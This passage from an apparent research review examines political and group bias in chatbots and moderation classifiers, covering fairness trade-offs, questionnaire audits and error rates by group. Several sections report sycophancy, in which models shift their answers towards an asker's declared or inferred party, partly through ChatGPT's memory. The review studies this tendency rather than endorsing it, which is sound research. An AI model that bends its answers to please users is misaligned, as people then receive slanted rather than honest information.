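An invented example shows how unequal flagging can be without any bias. Suppose sides A and B each publish 1,000 posts. Two percent of A's posts and 8 percent of B's break the rule. The same classifier screens both sides, and for each it catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 3 percent of acceptable posts. The resulting counts are averages, so some are fractions.

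| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 20 | 80 |
| Acceptable posts | 980 | 920 |
| Violations flagged | 18 | 72 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 29.4 | 27.6 |
| All flags | 47.4 | 99.6 |
| Share of posts flagged | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 38% | 72% |

The classifier flags 3 percent of acceptable posts from each side, but both sides still have something to complain about. It flags side B's posts more than twice as often as side A's, while 62 percent of its flags on side A's posts are mistakes, compared with 28 percent for side B.

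Flag rates are also an unreliable measure of how often each side breaks the rule. Side B breaks it four times as often as side A but receives only 2.1 times as many flags, because the classifier adds nearly 30 false flags to each side's total. Estimating the base rates from flag counts would therefore make the sides look more alike than they are.

### Why the standards of fairness conflict

One complaint assumes that flag rates should be equal, and the other assumes that precision, the share of flags that are correct, should be equal. The classifier in the example meets a third standard, equal error rates, meaning that it misses the same share of violations on both sides and has the same false positive rate for both. No useful classifier can meet all three standards when the base rates differ.

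Let *p* be the base rate, *t* the share of violations that the classifier catches, and *f* the false positive rate. The share of posts it flags is

$$pt+(1-p)f=f+p(t-f).$$

If *t* and *f* are the same for both sides, the two sides' flag rates differ by the difference in base rates multiplied by (*t* − *f*). In the example this is 0.06 × 0.87, or 5.2 percentage points. The difference disappears only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *f*. If *t* equals *f*, the classifier is useless because it flags acceptable posts at the same rate as violations.

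Precision follows from the number of correct flags for each wrong one:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{wrong flags}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{t}{f}.$$

Side A gets (20/980) × 30, or about 0.6, correct flags for each wrong one, and side B gets (80/920) × 30, or about 2.6. Equal error rates with unequal base rates must give unequal precision, unless the classifier never flags an acceptable post. In that case all its flags are correct, but the flag rates would still differ between the two sides.

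A site could try to fix this by treating the sides differently, but it would only replace one inequality with another:

- To bring side B's flags down to side A's level while keeping the 3 percent false positive rate, the classifier would have to miss three-quarters of side B's violations.
- To raise side A's flags to side B's level, it would have to flag about 80 acceptable posts even after catching all 20 of side A's violations.
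- To give side A the same precision as side B while still catching 90 percent of its violations, it would need a false positive rate of 0.7 percent for side A. Acceptable posts by side B would then be over four times as likely to receive a flag.

The original proofs concern risk scores of the kind that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, considers scores that mean the same thing in both groups, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend whichever group they belong to. It proves that such scores cannot also have equal averages across the groups, both among people who reoffend and among people who don't, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova derived the conflict between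 precision and error rates in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

Mathematics doesn't determine which standard to prefer. Someone who writes an acceptable post has most reason to care about the false positive rate. A human moderator reviewing flagged posts will care about precision, and a campaign that wants its supporters' posts to reach voters will care about the flag rate. A claim that a classifier is "unfair to conservatives" or "fair to both sides" is therefore incomplete unless the speaker names the standard.

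### Choosing what to prohibit

Base rates depend on the rule, and the side that breaks one rule more often may break another less often. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) examined 1.3 million tweets that members of Congress posted between 2009 and 2019. Using scores from Google's Perspective, they classified 15.1 percent of Democrats' tweets and 9.8 percent of Republicans' as toxic. Liberals were also more likely than conservatives to pass on toxic tweets. A neutral toxicity filter would therefore have flagged a larger share of Democratic politicians' tweets, while a neutral rule against unreliable news would have affected the Trump supporters in Mosleh's sample more.

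These percentages depend partly on the threshold Chang and colleagues chose. They called a tweet toxic if it scored above 0.237, one standard deviation above the average, and a site that acted only on much higher scores might find a different gap. The base rate also comes from a classifier, so if Perspective scores words that Democrats use more too highly, some of the apparent difference in conduct comes from the classifier's errors. Mosleh's team could replace its fact-checkers with Republican raters, but Chang and colleagues had no comparable way to check Perspective's scores for each party. Other researchers have little time left to rescore the tweets with the same tool, because the service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

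Even so, the contrast weakens the claim that neutral enforcement makes a policy neutral. A company that decides to police misinformation but tolerate rudeness, or the reverse, may be deciding which side it will flag more. Technology Policy Institute's *No Perfect Solution* argues more generally that "drawing lines inevitably favors one group over another". The company needn't intend that result and may have good reasons for the rule, but enforcing the rule evenly isn't enough to justify it.

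Deciding which attributes to protect involves the same kind of judgement. The best reason to leave out political parties is that they compete for power, so voters need to be free to attack them harshly. People can also leave a party more easily than they can change their race. All three companies protect religion, though people can leave a religion too and many religious organisations seek political influence. The companies' lists also differ. Only OpenAI names caste and only Microsoft names body size, so an insult about fat people is hate under Microsoft's definition and harassment under OpenAI's.

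Some of these choices could affect one party's supporters more than the other's. Microsoft names gender identity, for instance, a subject on which the American parties sharply disagree. If one side's ordinary arguments on that subject come closer to what the rule prohibits, a classifier will probably make more mistakes about that side. Audits of classifiers' errors can test whether this happens.

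### Identical sentences

Unequal conduct can't explain a gap in a paired test. If the swap is fair, both sets of sentences contain the same number of violations, so *p* in the formula for the flag rate is the same for both groups. Any gap must then come from a difference in *t* or *f*, which means the classifier makes more mistakes about one group than about the other. Rozado's party gap came from a test of this kind, so base rates can't account for it either.

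Base rates might still explain how a classifier came to behave this way. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in hateful posts as in acceptable ones. If 2 percent of the posts that mention group A are hateful, a post that mentions group A and contains the phrase has a 17 percent chance of being hateful. If 8 percent of the posts that mention group B are hateful, the chance for a post with the phrase rises to 47 percent. A classifier that had learned these frequencies and flagged posts above a 40 percent threshold would flag the phrase only when it appeared with group B's name.

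A site that relied on this classifier would block a harmless sentence because other people have written hateful things about the same group, even though the classifier's scores could be accurate on average across all the site's posts.

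## The view that the measured lean depends on the test and on who seems to be asking

Some researchers argue that when a questionnaire places a model on the left, the score reflects the test as much as the model, including how the questions are worded, which answers are allowed, and what sort of person seems to be asking. They doubt that a model has a single political position for a test to find, though they don't claim that models are neutral.

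The argument is about expressed opinions. It doesn't affect Rozado's test of insults, because a moderation classifier scores a text without any information about who asked for the score.

### Forced choices and open answers

An early paper reported that ChatGPT never declined to give a political opinion. In *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper's prompt constrained the answers too heavily to resemble real use. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) then measured how much such constraints affect models' answers.

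They used the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz turns the answers into an economic score (left to right) and a social score (libertarian to authoritarian). Twelve earlier papers had given the quiz to language models, and ten used prompts meant to make the models pick an option.

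Röttger and colleagues showed ten models the options without requiring a choice. Three of the four GPT models never picked one and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, from Mistral, gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Of 100 invalid replies that the researchers read, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and only six refused. When the researchers added pressure, for example by claiming that the user would lose their job without an answer, GPT-3.5 usually picked an option and GPT-4 hardly ever did.

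Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own chart for 2020. Both models tested still landed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

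Finally, the researchers asked the same two models for blog posts, podcast remarks and other free text, still requiring a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and the Mistral model did the same with 23. No proposition switched from disagreement to agreement, so the models may have tended to agree when given options. The free-text answers were more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend making claims about particular uses of a model over claims about its politics in general.

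### Averaging over many versions

If one version of a quiz is unreliable, researchers can average over many. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 300 configurations each, varying the language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other features. Most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, although the instructions, language and answer format all affected the results considerably.

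A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues worked out the quiz's secret scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Under their design, a model that guesses at random averages exactly zero on both axes. The smallest models scored near the centre, perhaps only because they barely responded to the content of the questions.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) replaces the quiz with requests for writing help, such as an essay or a rap, taken from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers replaced the subject of each request with one of 212 political issues and tested eight models on 1,000 of these templates. On at least 70 percent of the issues, each model took a single stance in most of its texts, though that stance was often neutral. On 17 of the 20 issues for which the researchers also had American voters'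 opinions, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On a scale from −1 (everyone opposed) to 1 (everyone in favour), the models were on average about 0.3 away from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans.

This result counts against the idea that questionnaires create the lean. Some of the critics who had asked for realistic tasks found a clear lean when they used them. However, the result is based on a small set of issues, and the voters were volunteers on a website, who may not represent their parties.

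### Telling the model who is asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what it infers the user believes. Training on human ratings probably strengthens it, because raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that sycophancy also affects political audits, because a model given a bare political questionnaire responds as if an academic had sent it and wanted liberal answers.

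In April 2026, the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through an API, with no system prompt. All six leaned left on the Political Compass Test, on a shorter quiz from Pew Research and on 1,540 Pew survey questions. A habit of agreeing can't explain the Political Compass result, because a model that agreed with every proposition would score to the right. By the researchers' count, 36 of the test's propositions are right-wing and 20 are left-wing.

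They then took the 500 Pew questions that divide the parties most and put one sentence before each, either "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat" instead. This is a paired test in which the swapped label describes the person asking. In a separate run on the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

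| Asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) | Asker expected to want the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Törnberg and Schimmel measured closeness with the Wasserstein distance that Santurkar and colleagues used, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The conservative sentence moved the models' answers 0.060 to 0.092 closer to Republicans' answers, depending on the model. The progressive sentence moved them only 0.003 to 0.017 closer to Democrats' answers. The average shifts were 0.081 and 0.010, so Törnberg and Schimmel describe the rightward shift as eight times larger.

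On a question with four options, 0.081 is about a quarter of a step. The percentages in the table change much more because they record only which party is nearer, and a small movement can reverse that. The asymmetry is well supported, but no particular ratio is reliable, including "eight times", because the calculation divides by a number close to zero. When the researchers averaged four runs and measured only the distance from Democrats, the progressive sentence had an average effect of 0.000 and the conservative one 0.150.

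The progressive sentence moved the models less partly because they had less room to move left. With no asker stated, they were already closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions, which left only 23 to 30 percentage points for a leftward move. The progressive sentence moved them about half that distance, while the conservative sentence moved them about 40 to 80 percent of the distance available to the right.

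### Accommodation, ideology or obedience

The models that leaned furthest left by default shifted most to the right when the asker was conservative. Across the six models, the correlation between default lean and rightward shift was 0.80, which Törnberg and Schimmel call the signature of accommodation to an audience. This result counts against one of the two other explanations they consider, that training has given the models a left-wing ideology that makes them resist conservative cues. If that were so, the models furthest to the left should have shifted least.

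The other explanation is that the models treat "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes but argue that it can't be the only cause, because following instructions alone should also make committed models move less.

The correlation doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. Suppose three models start 12, 8 and 4 points left of centre, and each follows an instruction to sound conservative by moving to 5 points right of centre. They move 17, 13 and 9 points, so the correlation between starting position and movement is perfect, even though the models only followed the instruction. The estimate is also imprecise. With only six models, the usual approximation gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.03 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.80.

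Earlier studies disagreed about whether language models move more easily to the left or to the right. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) attribute the disagreement to the models' starting points. They gave seven models persona prompts, which told them to act as one of 12 political characters. A model that starts on the left moves further under a right-wing persona than under a left-wing one, even if it gets no closer to the right-wing extreme than to the left-wing extreme. The size of the shift therefore doesn't show which instructions the model follows more readily.

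They also found that the persona accounted for 88 percent of the variation in scores on economic questions and 93 percent on social questions, while the choice of model accounted for less than 3 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they built much of this variation into the test by including personas such as a revolutionary leftist and a hardline authoritarian, so the result doesn't settle whether models have fixed politics. They cite another audit that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording, and in that audit the choice of model accounted for over 90 percent of the variation. Both results can be correct, because the share attributed to the model depends on what the researchers chose to vary.

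On some issues, a model's default stance can also persist despite instructions to the contrary. Röttger and colleagues found in *IssueBench* that the more favourably GPT-4o-mini wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a purely negative text on request (a correlation of −0.65 across issues). This looks more like the persistent disposition that Törnberg and Schimmel wanted to rule out. The two results don't conflict directly, since Törnberg and Schimmel compare models, while this correlation compares issues within one model.

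The last column of the table gives better evidence for accommodation. With no asker stated and no instruction to obey, the models guessed 75 percent of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer. When the researchers had the models describe who was probably asking, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

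However, the researchers acknowledge that a model's account of a prompt may not match the process that produces its answers. A model might also name the answer it would have given anyway. And the imagined asker was near the political center of the scale, averaging 3.9 from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

A smaller experiment in the same paper fits the theory less well. The researchers introduced the asker as a student doing civics homework, a retiree who had received a survey in the mail, or an "ordinary American". If the models leaned left mainly to please academics, the lean should have shrunk noticeably for the retiree. But answers moved away from Democrats' by only 0.032 for the retiree and 0.035 for the ordinary American, and hardly at all for the student. Introducing the asker as a conservative Republican moved them by 0.47 on the same questions. The study therefore shows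 convincingly that models adapt to a declared conservative, but it doesn't show that the default lean comes from adapting to an imagined liberal. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the default lean is real and don't claim that it would disappear under a neutral prompt.

### Loaded words and loaded premises

People rarely state their party before asking a question, but their vocabulary may reveal it. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They scored each answer on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning more support for what they called the "pro" side, broadly the liberal one.

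They first wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the answers differed by 0.74 points, toward the side whose terms the question used. Changing the terms switched the side the answer favored in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models. GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the closed models' switches. Its answers switched sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, compared with at most 0.9 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

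Reversals were rarer when the models wrote freely. The rate for the open-weight models was 9.8 percent, but it ranged from 7.8 to 20.5 percent depending on which LLM judge scored the texts. The effect also varied by topic, at 1.10 points for the war in Gaza and only 0.28 for immigration, even though the most familiar examples of loaded vocabulary come from immigration.

Loaded premises had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. One question about immigration might begin with pressure on public services and another with economic growth. The multiple-choice half of this result is hard to interpret because the models were responding to two different statements. Suppose a model agrees that immigration helps the economy and also agrees that it strains public services. The first answer scores 4, but the second scores 2 because the researchers reverse the scale for that statement. The model shows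 a two-point effect even though it holds both opinions consistently, as many people do. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore treat the multiple-choice figure as a difference in agreement and don't claim that it isolates a change of position. Free-text answers have a similar problem, because a question about strained services is likely to get an answer about them.

They also described the user in a short biography. Calling the user liberal or conservative changed the answers by 0.61 points (Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.48 points (Qwen 3.6 27B). Race, gender, age and education made little difference. Gemini is missing from this comparison because it left too many questions unanswered, more often when the biography called the user conservative.

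The researchers found that questions loaded towards the "pro" side moved answers by 0.74 points compared with neutral survey questions, while questions loaded towards the other side moved them by only 0.23. Törnberg and Schimmel found the opposite asymmetry, but they named the asker instead of rewording the question, so both findings may be right. Together, the findings give no reason to think that models generally yield more to conservatives.

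### ChatGPT users in their own accounts

In these experiments, the prompts state the user's politics or build them into the question, and the model has no access to previous conversations, while a real user's account may contain months of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* cites a 2025 study by Wang and others showing that the same prompt can get different replies through a bare API call than in real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions.

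In the four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts, according to the center's CITP Blog. The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Participants told the researchers their party, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT.

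Two LLM judges rated all the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They were not told which answers had used memory. An answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers under the same setting did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale.

With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Answers to Democrats moved by 0.11 and answers to Republicans by 0.08, although the Republican shift alone could be due to chance. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party 19 percent of the time and at least a point further away 14 percent of the time. For Democratic users, memory also reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first, from 56 to 48 percent, which can be counted without an LLM judge.

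The judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, whereas Convovo's prompt, sent through the API, had usually produced a named candidate.

The researchers call these analyses preliminary and say the numbers may change. The shift towards the user is also far smaller than those in the laboratory studies. Models can reverse their answers for someone who declares a party, but they seem to get a much weaker signal from ordinary memory, or to make much less use of it. This audit gives only modest support to the worry that chatbots will become echo chambers and to the hope that adaptation to the user will cancel out a default lean.

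A week after the vote, the team repeated the audit with 167 users. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026), also preliminary, reports a similar shift of 0.08 standard deviations towards the user's party, though chance is a more plausible explanation this time (p = 0.07). The questions now asked whom the user *should have* voted for, and ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Half of these answers came with memory on and half with it off, so personalisation doesn't appear to explain them. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT became less cautious because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense.

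Answers to a repeated set of news questions leaned towards the Democratic side by an average of about 0.9 points in both audits. Before the election, memory made a difference of 0.1 points, so the slant that everyone received was about nine times the part that depended on who was asking. The 0.9-point average isn't a clean measure of bias, because an accurate account of an event can favour one side and the judges may lean too.

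### Why the default still matters

If Törnberg and Schimmel are right that the models lean left because they presume a liberal questioner, that presumption is itself an asymmetry. A progressive gets agreeable answers without disclosing anything, while a conservative has to declare a party to get the same treatment. Someone who believes that these systems favour one side could accept every number in the paper and take the results as confirmation.

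The default matters most in software that other companies build on the API. A developer's program may send a question about tax policy with no information about who will read the answer. Unless the developer adds instructions, the model receives much the same request as in these audits' default condition. Bućan and colleagues' results suggest that a system prompt could change the answers considerably, but a developer who has never noticed the lean has no reason to write one.

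AI companies often object to API tests, as OpenAI did to Convovo's, because most people use the app. But IBTimes UK notes that developers use the API to build these models into their own products, which don't automatically get the app's safeguards. The API and the app also don't always give different results. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study that found errors in chatbots' election information. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive through the API. The organisation behind the study said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar, but this was an internal check and the study dealt mainly with accuracy.

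Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the asker's identity and report both the default score and how far it shifts with that identity. People who chat with an assistant that remembers them need to know the shift, because it shows how far the answers bend towards their own views. People who read a summary in another company's app will mostly get the default, because the app gives the model no information about its readers.

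## Whether moderation classifiers make more mistakes about some groups

In Rozado's test, OpenAI's classifier gave insults about women higher scores than the same insults about men. The classifier might have been catching more of the abuse aimed at women, or it might have been reacting to the word "women" wherever it appeared, in which case it would also flag harmless sentences about women. Rozado's test couldn't distinguish between these explanations because it included only insults, and no acceptable texts.

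Three audits published in 2025 provide much of the missing evidence. Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial services between March and August 2024, and counted both wrong flags and hate speech the services missed. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025) also audited five systems but counted only wrong flags. Fasching and Lelkes gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups to measure how much the systems disagreed.

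### Words that name a group

Hartmann and colleagues ran a paired test with 34 words for marginalised groups, such as "Muslim", "gay" and "woman". They replaced each with its dominant counterpart, such as "Christian", "straight" or "man". This gave 25,738 pairs of short template sentences and 9,190 pairs of real posts. Averaged across the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. But "Being Asian is fun" scored lower than "Being white is fun", at 0.21 compared with 0.33.

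Most of the marginalised groups received higher scores than their counterparts, though many of the differences were small. The word "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Words for Latinos usually lowered scores. OpenAI's classifier was the least affected overall. The differences were larger in harmless sentences, because a sentence full of abuse already scores near the maximum, so a group's name can't add much.

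The swaps in real posts are less reliable than the swaps in templates because some change the post's meaning. One post accused the Muslim world of attacking Christians, and after the swap it accused the Christian world of attacking Christians.

To find out which words caused mistakes, the researchers calculated Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide a text's score among its words. The method hides different combinations of words, records the score each time, and averages how much the score rises when a given word reappears. Suppose a two-word text scores 0.1 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only the first visible, 0.2 with only the second, and 0.7 with both. The first word adds 0.4 when the second is hidden and 0.5 when it is visible, so its contribution is 0.45. The second word's contribution is 0.15, and together they account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.7.

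Words such as "gay", "Muslim", "Christians" and "Chinese" contributed most to OpenAI's wrong flags on one collection of texts. For Google's Natural Language service, 26 of the 50 most influential words named a group. When the services missed hate, the words that lowered the score were often pleasant ones such as "lucky", "health" and "brave".

A classifier could learn this pattern from training data in which posts about some groups are labelled hateful more often than posts about others. In the real posts that the researchers used for the swaps, human annotators had labelled 97 percent of those with a Muslim-related word as hateful, compared with 63 percent of those with the word "Asian". Nobody outside the companies knows whether they trained their classifiers on these posts.

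Developers can train against the habit, as OpenAI did with its template sentences. Proebsting and colleagues checked how well this worked by testing the systems on a public set of similar templates. They define a group's speech suppression as

$$\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{acceptable text about the group})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{acceptable text})},$$

so that 1 means the group's texts receive wrong flags at the overall rate. For OpenAI's flags, the score was 0 for men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians and disabled people, and 0.1 for other religions. But it was 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. OpenAI's training seems to have removed the effect of most group names, at least in simple sentences, but not the names of sexual orientations.

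### Coded hate and wrong flags

A classifier that relies on group names and slurs should miss hate that contains neither. Hartmann and colleagues tested this with collections of texts that people had already labelled as hateful or acceptable. The table compares a collection of mostly explicit posts with one that focuses on stereotypes and coded hate.

| Service | Explicit: acceptable texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Coded: acceptable texts flagged | Coded: hateful texts missed |
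|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed a larger share of the coded hate than of the explicit hate, and wrongly flagged a larger share of the acceptable texts in the explicit collection than in the coded one. The difference in missed hate was greatest for OpenAI, which missed 9 percent of the explicit hate and 53 percent of the coded hate.

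The services did even worse on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of coded hate. One of its sentences ties people's worth to the melanin in their skin without naming a race or using a slur. Perspective missed 75 percent of the hateful sentences and flagged only 1 percent of the acceptable ones. Many of these misses were due to the threshold, because Perspective scored a hateful sentence higher than an acceptable one 83 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold would therefore catch more of this hate, but it would also block more acceptable posts.

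The error rates published for OpenAI's classifier on ToxiGen can't be right. The paper gives 5.6 percent for wrong flags and 33.2 percent for misses, which would imply 80.6 percent accuracy on a balanced collection, but it reports 70.3 percent. An earlier version of the audit, *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024), gives 33.2 and 56.0 percent, which would imply 55.4 percent accuracy. Rates of 3.3 and 56.0 percent would fit the reported accuracy, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. If so, OpenAI's classifier missed more than half of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, much as it did in the coded collection in the table.

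Two of the researchers also read 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15 to 27 percent of the wrong flags from four of the services, but 6 percent of Perspective's. Descriptions of hateful events or topics made up 9 to 35 percent, and counter-speech (replies that criticise a hateful statement) made up 6 to 9 percent. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hatred, made up 10 percent of OpenAI's wrong flags but none of Google's or Perspective's.

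These are shares of the mistakes, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. If counter-speech is rare in the collections, 6 percent of the mistakes could mean that the service flags most of it. Some of the flags counted as mistakes may also have been correct. Depending on the service, the readers either thought the text was hateful after all or couldn't decide how to classify it in 11 to 24 percent of cases.

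### Which groups fare worst

The answer depends on the service. Hartmann and colleagues measured how reliably each one ranked hateful texts above acceptable ones for eight groups. On this measure 100 percent is perfect and 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin. These are the best and worst results on ToxiGen:

| Service | Most accurate for | Least accurate for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disabled people (93%) | Women (82%) |
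| Amazon | Women (86%) | Black people (68%) |
| Google Natural Language | Women (76%) | Disabled people (41%) |
| Microsoft | Women (71%) | LGBTQIA+ people (49%) |
| Perspective | Women (90%) | Latinos (72%) |

OpenAI performed best on the group where Google performed worst, and vice versa. The result for women is based on only 202 sentences, so OpenAI's 82 percent may partly reflect chance. The other four services' results support the conclusion of *Watching the Watchers* that developers had mostly corrected an earlier bias concerning women.

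A low score in this table can mean that a service flags too much or too little. Google flagged too much. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jews, but only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 acceptable ones. But most services often missed hate aimed at disabled people, and Microsoft's in particular tended to miss hate aimed at Asians and Latinos.

Proebsting and colleagues examined wrong flags on a larger scale, using 543,859 online comments and other short texts, plus 23,722 longer ones, mainly film plots and television episode summaries. They tagged each text with any of nine groups it concerned. For the short texts, they used existing human labels of what was acceptable. For films and television, they used age ratings, reasoning that a chatbot should be able to write the plot of a film that 13-year-olds may watch.

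They then used regression to estimate how much each group tag changed the odds of a wrong flag, controlling for the other tags, the text's length, whether it was short or long-form, and whether the researchers had tagged it because of a slur. The table shows their coefficients as odds ratios for the three systems that return a yes-or-no answer. Llama Guard is a moderation model built on Meta's Llama, and the Claude column is for Claude with a moderation prompt from Anthropic.

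| Text concerns | OpenAI | Claude | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Women | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| White people | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Non-white people | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Christians | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Other religions | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| Straight people | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| LGBT people | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Disabled people | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

All three systems were much more likely to wrongly flag texts about religions other than Christianity. But the results don't fit a simple ranking of favoured and disfavoured groups. Texts about women were more likely to be wrongly flagged than texts about men, and texts about white people were more likely to be wrongly flagged than texts about non-white people. Texts about disabled people were about as likely to be wrongly flagged as texts about nobody in particular.

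This was not a paired test, and comments that mention Islam, for example, may include more borderline cases. OpenAI's results suggest that this matters. Its classifier hardly ever flagged template sentences about non-Christian religions but had three times the usual odds of wrongly flagging real texts about them, so the name of the religion can't be the whole cause of those errors.

The same caution applies to the film plots and television summaries. OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged about 15 percent of the longer texts about men, five times the overall rate, and Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter. Most of the wrong flags the researchers sampled from these two systems were for violence, so films and programmes about men may simply contain more of it.

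Claude's results for online comments are also doubtful. The paper reports that Claude wrongly flagged 60 percent of all acceptable comments, and that it wrongly flagged comments about white people at 1.97 times that rate, which would be an impossible 118 percent.

The categories of wrong flags also differed by group. Systems tended to wrongly flag texts about disabled people for self-harm, texts about straight and LGBT people for sexual content, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. A site that turned off the self-harm category would remove many of the wrong flags on texts about disabled people but few of those on texts about Muslims.

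This finding is weaker for Google, because some of its categories are topics rather than violations. It gave texts about disabled people high scores for "Health" and texts about non-Christian religions high scores for "Religion & Belief". Proebsting and colleagues measured suppression by each text's highest score in any category, but a high "Health" score may be an accurate label that no site would use to block anything.

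They also read 50 short texts that each of these three systems had wrongly flagged. Politics came up in 42 of OpenAI's, 35 of Claude's and 26 of Llama Guard's, compared with 6 of the 50 acceptable texts they read that Perspective had scored highly. Classifiers therefore wrongly block some ordinary political argument, but these counts don't show that political comments are more likely to be blocked than others, because many online comments are about politics anyway. The researchers also didn't record which side the comments took.

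### Political groups and disagreement between systems

Fasching and Lelkes included political groups among the 125 they tested. They built 7,668 hostile sentences about each group by combining "all" or "some", the group's name, an insult and, in most cases, a call to action of varying severity. Only the group's name differed between the sets of sentences, so the design is a large paired test. The next table gives average scores for two groups. The paper's text doesn't give a score from Mistral Large for Christians.

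| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's endpoint separates Christians and "woke people" by 0.397, about three times as much as any other system in the table. This fits its written rules, which protect religion but not political views. Mistral's endpoint shows hardly any difference, so a researcher who tested only OpenAI's might conclude that moderation systems in general protect Christians but not "woke people" from insults.

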